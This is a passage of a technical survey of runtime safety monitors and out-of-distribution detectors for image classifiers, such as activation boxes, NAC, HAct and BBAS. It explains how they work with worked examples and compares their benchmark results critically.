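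Wu and colleagues measure coarseness by dividing the single large box into a grid of equal cells and calculating the share of cells that the smaller boxes touch. This share, called the "resolution", helps in choosing the number of clusters. Having too many clusters is also a problem, because a box around a single trace accepts almost nothing else.

Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors on an MNIST network, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve cluster settings. They tested the monitors on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors raised few false alarms but missed many abnormal inputs, and smaller clusters reduced the number of misses. The last layer worked best for digits, but the fourth-to-last layer was usually better for a network trained on clothing. They found no general rule for choosing a layer.

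The test can hardly show whether recording the network's errors helps to catch new ones. The network misclassified only 0.24% of the training images, or about 14 per digit if that figure covers all 60,000 images, which left very few errors for building the extra boxes. It misclassified about 76 test digits, compared with 10,000 pictures of clothing that no digit classifier could get right, so the results are almost entirely about OOD inputs.

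In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) scored OOD detection and error avoidance separately. If a monitor flagged an ordinary image that the network got wrong, they counted it as a false alarm for OOD detection but a success for avoiding errors. They tested three monitors on 79 datasets with unknown classes, noise, severe sensor failures, shifted conditions or adversarial attacks, and concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than random flagging.

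### Monitors that tolerate small changes

In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) tested such monitors on a laboratory race track, where a network computed waypoints for a vehicle from camera images. False alarms became a practical problem because slight changes in daylight triggered warnings when nothing unusual had happened. Cheng considers a false-alarm rate of 1% unacceptable for driving.

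Cheng solved this by building the monitor from ranges instead of single values. For each training image, Cheng calculates how far each monitored activation could move if every input number changed by up to a limit Δ. For example, a neuron with weights of 0.5 and −0.3, a constant of 0.1 and inputs of 2 and 1 has an activation of 0.8. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the activation can move by at most 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, so it stays between 0.72 and 0.88. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for every monitored neuron.

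A box monitor then expands its box to cover all these ranges. An on-off monitor stores a 1 if the whole range is above the threshold, a 0 if none of it is, and "don't care" (written –) if the range crosses the threshold. The pattern 1––0 stands for four patterns, but a decision diagram needs only two conditions to store it. Cheng also describes a version that uses two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals the activation falls in.

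This makes it possible to prove that the monitor never warns about an input that differs from some training image by at most Δ in every value. The values can be pixels or the activations of an earlier layer.

On the track, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. At ten images per second, that would be one false alarm every 80 seconds on average instead of one every 16. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but doesn't give the detection rates. Some other monitors had no false alarms but hardly ever warned, probably because the calculated ranges are worst cases, which tend to widen with each layer.

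The proof also implies a security weakness, because a monitor built to ignore small changes can't be expected to detect attacks that consist of them. If Δ applies to the pixels, the monitor is guaranteed not to flag any adversarial example made by changing a training image by up to Δ, even if the network's answer changes completely.

### Use in vehicles and other safety-critical systems

Cheng and colleagues intended their 2018 monitor for cars, and they also tried it on a motorway driving system that has to identify the car in front. One component of the system detects vehicles, another detects lanes, and a neural network then selects which detected vehicle, if any, is the car in front. They applied the monitor to this network, but the paper gives no results for it.

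*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) includes the monitor in an open-source toolbox for safety engineers. The toolbox links each technique to a step in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The monitor is meant to supply evidence while the car is driving. According to the paper, a proprietary version of the toolbox helped to assess a component that Audi had developed for level-3 motorway driving, where the car drives itself but the driver must be ready to take over. The paper doesn't say whether the monitor ran in the car. Its front-car example uses formal verification instead, to check whether the network could select a vehicle that isn't there.

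Cheng and colleagues explain in the 2023 tutorial that box monitors can also be combined with formal verification. Engineers can try to prove that no activations inside the box lead to a specified unsafe output, such as an extreme steering angle. If they succeed, that output can't occur unless the monitor raises an alarm. The proof needs to cover only the layers after the monitored one, which makes it much easier than verifying the whole network. However, it doesn't show that the output is right for the scene in front of the car.

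The toolbox has also been used in medicine. In *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments*, Sahu, Vállez and colleagues (2020) monitored a network used to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and they reported enough detail to count the errors caught. The network got 784 of 3,483 images wrong (22.5%). The table groups the images by where their exact activation pattern had occurred in training.

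| Pattern seen in training for | Images | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The predicted class only | 3,334 | 720 (22%) |
| Both classes | 122 | 55 (45%) |
| Neither class | 27 | 9 (33%) |

The monitor flagged only the 27 images with new patterns. The network had misclassified 9 of them, so the monitor caught 1.1% of the 784 errors. Flagging 27 images at random would have caught about six. The 1.1% is far worse than the 69% on MNIST, although both tests used the strictest setting. The retina network probably made most of its mistakes on images that resembled its training data.

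A pattern seen in both classes was a better sign of an error than a new pattern. However, the network's average confidence on images with patterns seen in both classes was only 51% to 53%, and the minimum for two classes is 50%, so a simple confidence check would probably have found many of them. On images with new patterns, average confidence was at least 92%, which Sahu and colleagues see as evidence that confidence doesn't reveal unfamiliar cases. They also found that the patterns could be used to show doctors training images similar to the patient's.

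In a second project, the same toolbox supported a system that detects pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels. The developers decided against run-time monitoring there because human operators already check the alarms.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested similar ideas on a network that detects runways during landing. They distinguish three kinds of monitor: those that check the operating conditions, those that compare inputs with the training data, and those that look for abnormal behaviour in the model's internal states or outputs. They recommend combining all three and comparing them with the same safety measures.

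## Out-of-distribution benchmarks: neuron activation coverage

Out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks label every image from the network's own dataset as normal, even if the network misclassifies it, and every image from another dataset as abnormal. Neuron activation coverage (NAC) became known for its results on one such benchmark, OpenOOD.

### The OpenOOD protocol

OpenOOD gives every detector the same trained classifiers, so a better score can't come from a better network. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, three times each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the published results for these datasets are averages over the three copies. For ImageNet, they used publicly available trained networks, mainly ResNet-50.

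With CIFAR-10 as the normal dataset, a test has four steps:

1. Set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for tuning and keep the other 9,000 for the test.
2. Tune the detector on those 1,000 images and on 1,000 OOD images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. The OOD images come from 20 classes that don't appear in the test.
3. Score the 9,000 normal images and all the images in each OOD dataset, and compute AUROC and FPR95 for each dataset.
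4. Average the results over the near-OOD datasets and over the far-OOD datasets.

Zhang and colleagues set aside separate images for tuning because earlier papers had chosen their settings on the test images, which inflates results. They also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scenery images whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They left out two older datasets because obvious artefacts in the images made detection trivial.

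Of the roughly 40 methods tested this way, none was best overall. ASH, which removes the smaller activations in a late layer before computing the class scores, had the best far-OOD result on ImageNet, an AUROC of 95.74%. On CIFAR-10 it scored 78.49%, well below the 90.73% from simply flagging inputs with low softmax confidence.

### How NAC defines a neuron's state

Liu and colleagues introduced NAC in 2023 and tested it on OpenOOD. NAC measures how often the training data put each neuron into the state that a new input produces. The state combines the neuron's activation with its influence on the network's output:

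state = σ(*z* × ∂D/∂*z*)

Here *z* is the activation, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform vector, which gives every class the same probability, and the network's output. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, so D is zero when the output is also uniform and grows as the network becomes more confident. The gradient ∂D/∂*z* is the rate at which D changes with the activation. The sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−α*x*)), maps the result into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply the function rises.

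The gradient has a simple form. The effect on D of a small change in the score of class *i* is *pᵢ* − *uᵢ*, the class's probability minus its share under the uniform vector. The quantity inside the sigmoid is therefore

*z* × ∂D/∂*z* = sum over classes of (*z* × ∂scoreᵢ/∂*z*) × (*pᵢ* − *uᵢ*)

The first factor is roughly what the neuron contributes to the score of class *i*, and the second reflects how confident the network is.

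Suppose a network has two classes, and a neuron with an activation of 2 feeds into their scores with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. If the network gives the classes probabilities of 90% and 10%, the product is 2 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8, and with α = 1 the state is 0.69. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, the same activation gives a product of 0.2 and a state of 0.55. A neuron with a weight of 0.5 to both classes would have a state of exactly 0.5 whatever its activation, because raising both scores equally doesn't change the probabilities.

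Liu and colleagues include influence because an unusual activation matters less if it has no effect on the answer. In tests on ImageNet using only the last part of ResNet-50, coverage of the raw activations gave an AUROC of 89.42%. The full state, which combines the activation, its effect on the class scores and the network's confidence, gave 94.57%. Leaving out any one of these three lowered the AUROC to 89.47% or less.

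The state therefore depends on the network's output as well as its internal activity. If the network assigns every class the same probability, every gradient is zero and every neuron's state is 0.5, whatever the activations. Some of what NAC detects may be low confidence, which a detector can also measure directly from the output.

### From states to a score

NAC runs a sample of training images through the network and estimates, for each neuron, the density κ of the states they produce. The coverage of a state is

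coverage = min(κ, *r*) / *r*

The constant *r* is the density at which a state counts as fully covered. An input's score is the average coverage over the neurons in a layer, summed over the chosen layers. A high score means a familiar input, so the detector flags low scores, unlike surprise adequacy, which flags high ones.

Liu and colleagues estimate the density with a histogram. Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs, each neuron's range is divided into ten bins of width 0.1, and *r* is 0.5. The density in a bin is the number of training inputs in it divided by 100 (1,000 × 0.1). The table shows a new input that falls in a bin with many training inputs on one neuron, a bin with few on another, and an empty bin on a third.

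| Neuron | Training inputs in the bin | Density | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 120 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The input's score is (1 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.4. With these settings, a bin is fully covered once it holds 50 training inputs, so coverage is simply the count divided by 50, up to a maximum of 1. Liu and colleagues set this number directly instead of *r*. (They also space their bins on a logarithmic scale, which the example leaves out.)

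Without the cap, neuron A would count 12 times as much as neuron B, and a few very common states would dominate the score. If the cap is too low, stray training images have too much influence. At *r* = 0.01, for example, a single training image would fill a bin, so neuron B would have full coverage and the score would rise to 0.67.

NAC uses bins, like k-multisection coverage, but it scores an input by how full its bins were after training, so the score is meaningful for a single input. It can also detect gaps between training states that a bounding box misses. If a neuron's training states are all close to 0.2 or 0.8, a box accepts a state of 0.5, while NAC gives it a coverage of 0.

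Like a box, though, NAC checks each neuron separately, so an unusual combination of familiar states gets the maximum score. The gradient reduces this problem somewhat because it depends on the whole output. NAC also keeps one histogram per neuron for all classes combined, so unlike surprise adequacy, it can't detect a state that is unusual only for the predicted class.

The histograms need little data. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 training images, an average of one per class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 1% of the training images worked about as well as all of them.

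### Far-OOD results

Liu and colleagues compared NAC with 21 other methods, and the table shows AUROC for NAC and three of the others. ViM combines the class scores with a measure of how far a trace departs from the main directions in which training traces vary. The nearest-neighbour method uses the distance from a trace to nearby training traces.

| Normal data | OOD data | NAC | ViM | Nearest neighbour | Softmax confidence |
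| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | 94.86% | 94.76% | 94.26% | 92.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.05% | 94.50% | 92.67% | 91.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 95.64% | 95.15% | 93.16% | 89.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenery (Places365) | 91.85% | 89.49% | 91.77% | 88.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | *Average* | 94.60% | 93.48% | 92.96% | 90.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | 93.15% | 81.89% | 82.36% | 76.08% |
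| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 92.40% | 83.14% | 84.15% | 78.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 89.32% | 85.91% | 83.66% | 77.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenery (Places365) | 73.05% | 75.85% | 79.43% | 79.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | *Average* | 86.98% | 81.70% | 82.40% | 77.76% |

NAC had the best average of all 22 methods on both datasets. Its average FPR95 was 18.31% on CIFAR-10, compared with 25.05% for ViM, and 40.14% on CIFAR-100, compared with 50.74%. (The paper describes FPR95 with normal images as the positive class, unlike OpenOOD.)

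On CIFAR-10, NAC's AUROC was only about one percentage point higher than ViM's, and it varied between copies of the network with a standard deviation of half a point. NAC's lead over ViM was much larger on CIFAR-100, but RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis detector, did better than ViM there, with an average AUROC of 82.92%.

NAC did badly on scenery with the CIFAR-100 network, where even softmax confidence beat it by six points and RMDS beat it by ten. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network's low accuracy, 77%, makes its neurons unstable. That can't be the whole explanation, because RMDS did better with the same network, and NAC itself did well with it on digits and house numbers.

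An average over four datasets can hide large differences in a detector's scores. One detector that computes Mahalanobis distances at several layers scored 99.17% on handwritten digits with the CIFAR-10 network, the best result of any method, but 52.47% on scenery. Using different OOD datasets could therefore change the ranking.

The three far-OOD datasets for ImageNet are one of textures, one of plant and animal photographs, and a varied collection called OpenImage-O. Liu and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table shows the average AUROC over the three datasets.

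| Network | NAC | ASH | ViM | Softmax confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 95.29% | 95.74% | 92.68% | 85.23% |
| Vision transformer | 93.16% | 51.55% | 92.84% | 86.04% |

ASH was slightly better than NAC on ResNet-50 but close to chance on the transformer. NAC's record on ImageNet therefore depends on its average over both networks. NAC's consistency across the two is useful to an engineer who must choose a detector before knowing which network it will be used with.

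Liu and colleagues also applied NAC to three versions of ResNet-50 trained with methods meant to improve OOD detection. The detectors designed for those networks had AUROCs of 84% to 90%, and NAC raised the AUROCs to between 93% and 95%. NAC didn't score higher on any of the three than the 95.29% it reached on the ordinary network, so the special training didn't help NAC.

### Near-OOD results, layers and settings

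The main results leave out near-OOD images, which are harder to detect because they resemble the training data. An appendix reports one such test, with CIFAR-10 as the normal dataset and CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as OOD. NAC averaged 90.88% AUROC, and the nearest-neighbour method averaged 90.64%. The difference is about as large as the variation between copies of the network, so they effectively tied on AUROC. NAC had a clearer advantage in FPR95, 30.80% against 34.01%. Liu and colleagues didn't report near-OOD results for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

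ResNets have four blocks of layers, and NAC uses all four. The next table shows how NAC's far-OOD AUROC changes as it uses more blocks, starting with the one nearest the output.

| Blocks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 93.21% | 58.37% | 94.57% |
| 4 and 3 | 94.35% | 85.25% | 95.05% |
| 4, 3 and 2 | 94.46% | 86.94% | 95.23% |
| All four | 94.60% | 86.98% | 95.29% |

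The last block alone is nearly enough on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 it does little better than chance. NAC's large lead there depends on the earlier blocks. Liu and colleagues cite research that links early layers to an image's style and later layers to its meaning. This may also explain the poor result on scenery, since scenery photographs are closer in style to CIFAR images than digits or textures are.

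Liu and colleagues varied one setting at a time for the last block on CIFAR-10. AUROC was 91.51% at *r* = 0.1, peaked at 93.21% at *r* = 1 and fell to 90.38% at *r* = 50. The steepness α mattered far more than *r*, although they describe NAC as sensitive to *r*. AUROC was 85.48% at α = 1, 93.21% at α = 100 and 54.69% at α = 1,000. In the two-class example above, products of 0.2 and 0.8 give distinct states at α = 1, but at α = 100 both states round to 1 and fall in the same histogram bin. The number of bins had a moderate effect, with an AUROC of 93.21% for 50 bins and 89.69% for 1,000.

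The best settings also differ between layers. For CIFAR-10, the chosen steepness (α) was 100 in the last block, 1,000 in the third and 0.001 in the first two. Liu and colleagues searched over three bin counts, six values for the number of images that fills a bin, and five or six values of α, then kept the combination that worked best on OpenOOD's tuning images. These include OOD images, so the published results relied on examples of abnormal data even though the histograms need only normal data. On ImageNet, those examples came from OpenImage-O, which is also the source of one of the three test sets. No image appears in both, but tuning on images from the same source may still favour that test.

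A random search for layer weights raised the average on CIFAR-10 further, from 94.60% to 95.80%.

### Coverage as a measure of the network

Liu and colleagues also used NAC to compare networks instead of inputs. They averaged each neuron's coverage over its whole range of states, reasoning that a network should handle unfamiliar kinds of images better if its training data exercised more of that range. This is close to the original idea of coverage in software testing.

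The researchers tested neuron activation coverage on networks trained on some kinds of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and evaluated on another, such as sketches. They saved each network repeatedly during training and checked whether ranking the saved versions by coverage matched ranking them by accuracy on the new kind of image. For ResNet-18, the rank correlation averaged 0.62, compared with 0.57 for the usual method of measuring accuracy on held-out images of the familiar kinds. For a vision transformer, it was 0.41 compared with 0.30. Picking the version with the highest coverage improved average accuracy on the new kind of image by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on the network.

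### Activation histograms

NAC builds one histogram per neuron from many training images, whereas *HAct* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2023) builds one histogram per image from all the connections in a layer. For each connection, it multiplies the incoming number by the weight and takes the absolute value. A neuron that receives 2 and 1 with weights of 0.5 and −0.3 adds the values 1.0 and 0.3 to the histogram.

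The detector measures the Wasserstein distance between this histogram and the average histogram of training images in the predicted class. This distance reflects how much of one histogram would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. The detector flags the image if the distance is too large in any monitored layer. The histogram doesn't record which connection produced which value, so HAct can detect a change in the mix of strong and weak signals but not a rearrangement of them.

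Mondal and Sundaramoorthi report an AUROC of 99.98% and an FPR95 of 0.03% with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. LINe, the best earlier method in their comparison, scored 95.03% and 20.70%. Their averages aren't directly comparable with NAC's because they cover four OOD datasets from an older benchmark, two of which contain scenery.

These results depend on ignoring connections with values close to zero. Without a cut-off in the convolutional layer, FPR95 rose to 23.26% and AUROC fell to 95.29%. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi chose the cut-off by comparing results on the test datasets, a practice that OpenOOD's tuning images are meant to prevent. But precise tuning of the cut-off can't explain the whole result, because every value they tried from 0.0001 to 0.01 in the convolutional layer gave an FPR95 of 0.03%.

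HAct did much worse on a small network trained on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with deer and ships as the OOD images. Its AUROC was 67.12% using only the final layer. Adding a convolutional layer raised this to as much as 94.42%, but FPR95 was still 24%. Deer and ships come from the same source as the normal images, so the detector can distinguish them only by their content. The ImageNet test compares images from different collections, which may also differ in incidental ways, such as how the images were selected or resized. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi report no check for such differences, though one is needed to interpret a near-perfect score.

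Later research doesn't seem to have treated HAct's figures as the state of the art. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same type of network on ImageNet and reports the same scores for LINe as the HAct paper. It reports an AUROC 0.64 percentage points higher than that of its closest competitor, fDBD, so its comparison evidently did not include HAct.

### Binary patterns from convolutional layers

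The on-off monitor that Cheng and colleagues built in 2018 was limited to narrow layers near the output. In *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to convolutional layers, where neurons that share weights form a channel. They reduce each channel to one number, usually its highest activation, and write 1 for the strongest channels and 0 for the rest. A layer with 512 channels of 28 by 28 neurons becomes a pattern of 512 bits instead of about 401,000.

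The score is the Hamming distance to the nearest training pattern. Olber and colleagues combine several layers by adding scaled distances or taking a majority vote. They use a set of OOD images to help choose the layers, the cut-off between strong and weak channels, and the threshold.

Their approach records which combination of channels is active, but not how strongly each one activates. NAC instead uses the strength of each activation without considering the combination. Liu and colleagues argue that binary states lose valuable detail, but they did not include this detector in their comparison.

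Olber and colleagues used a different test from OpenOOD's. Each trial uses three datasets, one for normal images, one for tuning and one for the final test. They rotated seven image datasets through these roles in 308 trials, so the results don't depend on a single favorable choice of tuning images.

On VGG-16, the neuron activation coverage detector averaged 91.37% AUROC, compared with 88.36% for the next-best method, a Mahalanobis detector. On ResNet-50 it scored 85.67%, almost the same as the 85.61% of ODIN, which Liang and colleagues developed from softmax confidence. Plain softmax confidence scored 76.15% on both networks.

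The new detector did worse than ODIN when CIFAR-10 was the normal dataset, which the averages don't show. On VGG-16 it scored 83.59%, while ODIN scored 91.52%, and the gap on ResNet-50 was similar. The new detector made up for this on other datasets, scoring nearly 100% on handwritten digits and 93% on Tiny ImageNet with VGG-16.

Olber and colleagues also measured the detector's accuracy after setting its threshold on the tuning images. The best version was right 83% of the time on VGG-16 and 80% on ResNet-50. A detector with an AUROC above 90% can still misjudge about one image in six if its threshold was set on a different kind of OOD data from the kind it is later used on.

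### NAC since 2023

OpenOOD was still in use in 2026. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) introduces another activation-based detector and tests it on all of the benchmark's normal datasets and on several newer types of network.

In *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026) adapted NAC to networks that output a number instead of a class. Such a network has no class probabilities to compare with a uniform vector, so they replaced the divergence with the distance between the network's prediction and its average prediction on normal data. They kept the rest of the method the same.

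They trained small networks on ten tables of numerical data and created OOD inputs by shifting every value by about four standard deviations. They compared NAC with two established ways of estimating uncertainty. One trains ten networks and measures how much their predictions disagree, and the other runs a single network ten times with random neurons switched off. NAC's score correlated most strongly with whether an input was OOD on six of the ten datasets. But the shift was large, so this resembles a far-OOD test. The results also don't show how NAC compares with image OOD detectors published since 2023.

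Franke and colleagues then checked whether the scores were higher for normal inputs on which the network made larger errors. NAC had the weakest correlation of the three methods on seven of the ten datasets. They see this as an advantage because the score responds to unfamiliar inputs and is less affected by ordinary errors, but it is a serious limitation for a monitor that has to catch wrong predictions.

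## Out-of-distribution benchmarks: near cases, layers and tuning

NAC did well on far-OOD images, but Liu and colleagues reported only one near-OOD test of it. In March 2026, Yahiaoui and colleagues published Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS), with near-OOD results on all four of OpenOOD's normal datasets and a breakdown by layer. These results make BBAS a good case for seeing what a benchmark score depends on.

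### How BBAS works

Henzinger and colleagues' original box monitor could only accept or reject an input. BBAS also draws boxes around training activations, but it counts how many values fall outside them.

For each channel in a convolutional layer, BBAS records three numbers: the fraction of positions where the channel is active, its lowest value and its highest value. It takes these values before ReLU, so the lowest can be negative. It also includes the activations of the penultimate layer, which feeds the class scores. Yahiaoui and colleagues rescale everything except the fractions, so the detector responds to the relative pattern across channels rather than their overall strength.

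They then build and use the detector in three steps:

1. Within each class, group the training images into clusters with similar active fractions. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of images, so 5,000 images form 70 clusters of about 71 images each.
2. For each cluster, record the lowest and highest value of every number. These ranges form the cluster's box.
3. For a new image, count how many of its numbers fall outside each box of the predicted class. The smallest count is the score.

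Suppose a network has one channel and one penultimate neuron, and the predicted class has two clusters. (The example leaves out the rescaling.)

| | New image | Box 1 | Box 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active fraction | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Lowest value | −1 | −2 to −0.5 | −1.5 to 0 |
| Highest value | 3 | 1 to 2.5 | 2 to 4 |
| Penultimate neuron | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| *Numbers outside the box* | | 2 | 1 |

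The second box fits better, so the score is 1.

With this many numbers, a test that flags an image whenever any number falls outside its training range would be useless. If a cluster has 71 training images, an ordinary image of the same kind has a chance of up to 2/72, or 2.8%, of falling outside the range for a given number. With 1,000 numbers, about 28 could fall outside even though nothing is wrong. A threshold on how many fall outside can allow for this.

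Like boundary coverage, the count does not measure how far each value is outside the box, so a second version of BBAS adds up the distances to the box. In the example, this gives a score of 0.3, which would rise to 8.4 if the penultimate neuron's activation were 9.

Both versions can also average their scores over classes, weighted by the network's probabilities. If the network gives an image a 60% probability of "cat", with a score of 1, and a 40% probability of "dog", with a score of 6, the averaged score is 3. On ImageNet, averaging raised the far-OOD AUROC of the count from 91.83% to 95.11%. Some of this gain may come from the network's confidence, because an uncertain prediction gives more weight to classes whose boxes fit badly.

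### The trade-off between near and far

Yahiaoui and colleagues started with the penultimate layer alone and added convolutional layers one at a time, working back towards the input. The table shows AUROC for the count without averaging.

| Layers | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-100 far | CIFAR-100 near |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penultimate only | 92.52% | 90.04% | 83.48% | 79.62% |
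| + last 1 | 92.94% | 90.25% | 84.74% | 77.73% |
| + last 2 | 94.47% | 90.67% | 88.03% | 77.45% |
| + last 3 | 95.24% | 90.75% | 90.01% | 77.05% |
| + last 4 | 95.45% | 90.68% | 89.91% | 76.21% |

On CIFAR-100, adding four layers to the detector raised far-OOD AUROC by more than six points but lowered near-OOD AUROC by more than three. A neuron in an early layer receives input from only a small patch of the image, so it responds to edges, colours and textures. Far-OOD images such as handwritten digits differ from photographs in all three. Near-OOD images are photographs of other objects, and their patches are much like those in the training data, so the extra activations mostly add noise.

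On CIFAR-10, near-OOD AUROC hardly changed. The difference may be due to the amount of data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, which gives clusters of about 23 images. The extremes of such a small group are unreliable. Yahiaoui and colleagues also found that splitting CIFAR-100 classes into more clusters slightly lowered near-OOD AUROC.

The choice of summary had a similar effect. Boxes built only from active fractions gave the best far-OOD result on CIFAR-10, 95.83%, and the worst near-OOD result on CIFAR-100, 72.06%. Yahiaoui and colleagues recommend combining all the summaries, though the combination was best in only two of the four comparisons.

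NAC may face the same trade-off, because its far-OOD lead on CIFAR-100 also came from earlier layers.

In 2025, *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that the trade-off can occur even within one layer. If two neurons each feed a class with a weight of 1, raising one activation by 2 and lowering the other by 2 leaves the class score unchanged. ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons in its penultimate layer and only 1,000 ImageNet classes, so many combinations of changes leave every class score unchanged. The paper's method, ActSub, splits each trace into a "decisive" part, which largely determines the class scores, and an "insignificant" part, which barely affects them. The table shows the AUROC from comparing each part with training traces.

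| Part of the trace | Far-OOD | Near-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insignificant | 92.74% | 67.51% |
| Whole trace | 87.77% | 71.75% |
| Decisive | 76.34% | 70.18% |

According to the paper, training pulls the decisive part towards the known classes, even for unfamiliar images, but has little effect on the insignificant part, which therefore keeps general information about the image. This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind NAC, which gives less importance to activations with little effect on the answer.

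The decisive part is more useful with a different score. When SCALE, a detector described below, was applied to the decisive part alone instead of the whole trace, its near-OOD AUROC rose from 81.36% to 84.90%, but its far-OOD AUROC fell from 96.53% to 93.58%. ActSub combines SCALE's score on the decisive part with the score from the insignificant part, and reached an AUROC of 84.24% on near-OOD images and 96.96% on far-OOD images.

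### BBAS against other detectors

The next table compares BBAS with four other detectors on OpenOOD's ResNets. It uses the averaged count. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and RMDS is the variant of the Mahalanobis detector that beat ViM on CIFAR-100.

| Test | BBAS | Nearest neighbour | RMDS | SCALE | Softmax confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, far | 94.50% | 92.96% | 92.20% | 86.39% | 90.73% |
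| CIFAR-100, far | 88.65% | 82.40% | 82.92% | 81.42% | 77.76% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 94.83% | 93.16% | 88.06% | 93.98% | 90.13% |
| ImageNet, far | 95.11% | 90.18% | 86.38% | 96.53% | 85.23% |
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.74% | 90.64% | 89.80% | 84.84% | 88.03% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 79.96% | 80.18% | 80.15% | 80.99% | 80.27% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.58% | 81.57% | 82.57% | 84.84% | 83.34% |
| ImageNet, near | 78.60% | 71.10% | 76.99% | 81.36% | 76.02% |

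BBAS had the best far-OOD result on three of the four datasets, but its advantage mostly disappears on near-OOD images. On CIFAR-100 it did slightly worse than softmax confidence, and on ImageNet-200 it was only 0.24 points better. An AUROC of 78.60% is of limited practical use. To catch 95% of the near-OOD images on ImageNet, BBAS would also have to flag 66% of the ordinary ones.

Yahiaoui and colleagues left NAC out of their main comparison. NAC's published far-OOD results are level with those of BBAS on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and worse on CIFAR-100.

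### Rankings that change with the network

SCALE is the best detector in the table on ImageNet, but only when the network is a ResNet. It divides the sum of all penultimate activations by the sum of the largest ones, then multiplies every activation by *e* to the power of that ratio. It uses the scaled activations to compute the class scores, and from these the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of *e* to the power of each class score. Under this definition, a low energy score suggests an OOD input.

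After ReLU, no activation is negative, so the ratio is always at least 1. For activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the top two counted as large, the ratio is 10/7, and SCALE multiplies everything by 4.2. Many newer networks have no ReLU at that point, so their activations can be negative. For activations of −5, −1, 1 and 4, the ratio is −1/5, and SCALE shrinks everything to 82% of its size. A scaled version of ASH uses the same ratio and has the same problem.

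*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* explains this failure and proposes a method, RAS, that avoids it. RAS sorts the penultimate activations of each training image and averages the sorted lists into one profile. For a new image, it replaces the highest activation with the highest value in the profile, the second highest with the second, and so on. With a profile of 5, 2 and 1, activations of 0.5, 9 and 3 become 1, 5 and 2. The energy score then depends only on how the neurons rank, not on how extreme their activations are. RAS therefore discards the information that bounding boxes use, yet it improved on the plain energy score in all eight combinations of dataset and network tested.

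The table shows the average AUROC over ImageNet's five near- and far-OOD datasets. ReAct caps unusually high activations. EfficientNet-B0 and ConvNeXt-B are newer convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy score | 84.03% | 76.76% | 59.36% | 72.35% |
| ReAct | 87.15% | 84.27% | 80.85% | 79.12% |
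| ASH (scaled) | 89.68% | 56.18% | 26.86% | 22.68% |
| SCALE | 90.42% | 59.05% | 65.22% | 68.64% |
| RAS | 86.55% | 83.78% | 84.86% | 81.48% |

The two best detectors on ResNet-50 were the two worst on the transformer, where ASH fell far below chance. RAS ranked fourth of these five on ResNet-50 but first on ConvNeXt-B and the transformer.

ActSub's ranking also changed with the network. With SCALE, it had the best far-OOD AUROC on ResNet-50, but on ViT-B/16 it scored 90.64%, behind ViM (92.84%), RMDS (92.60%) and several others. BBAS adapted better to ViT-B/16, where its averaged count scored 92.02% on far-OOD images, close to ViM, and had the best near-OOD result, 82.33%, compared with 80.09% for RMDS.

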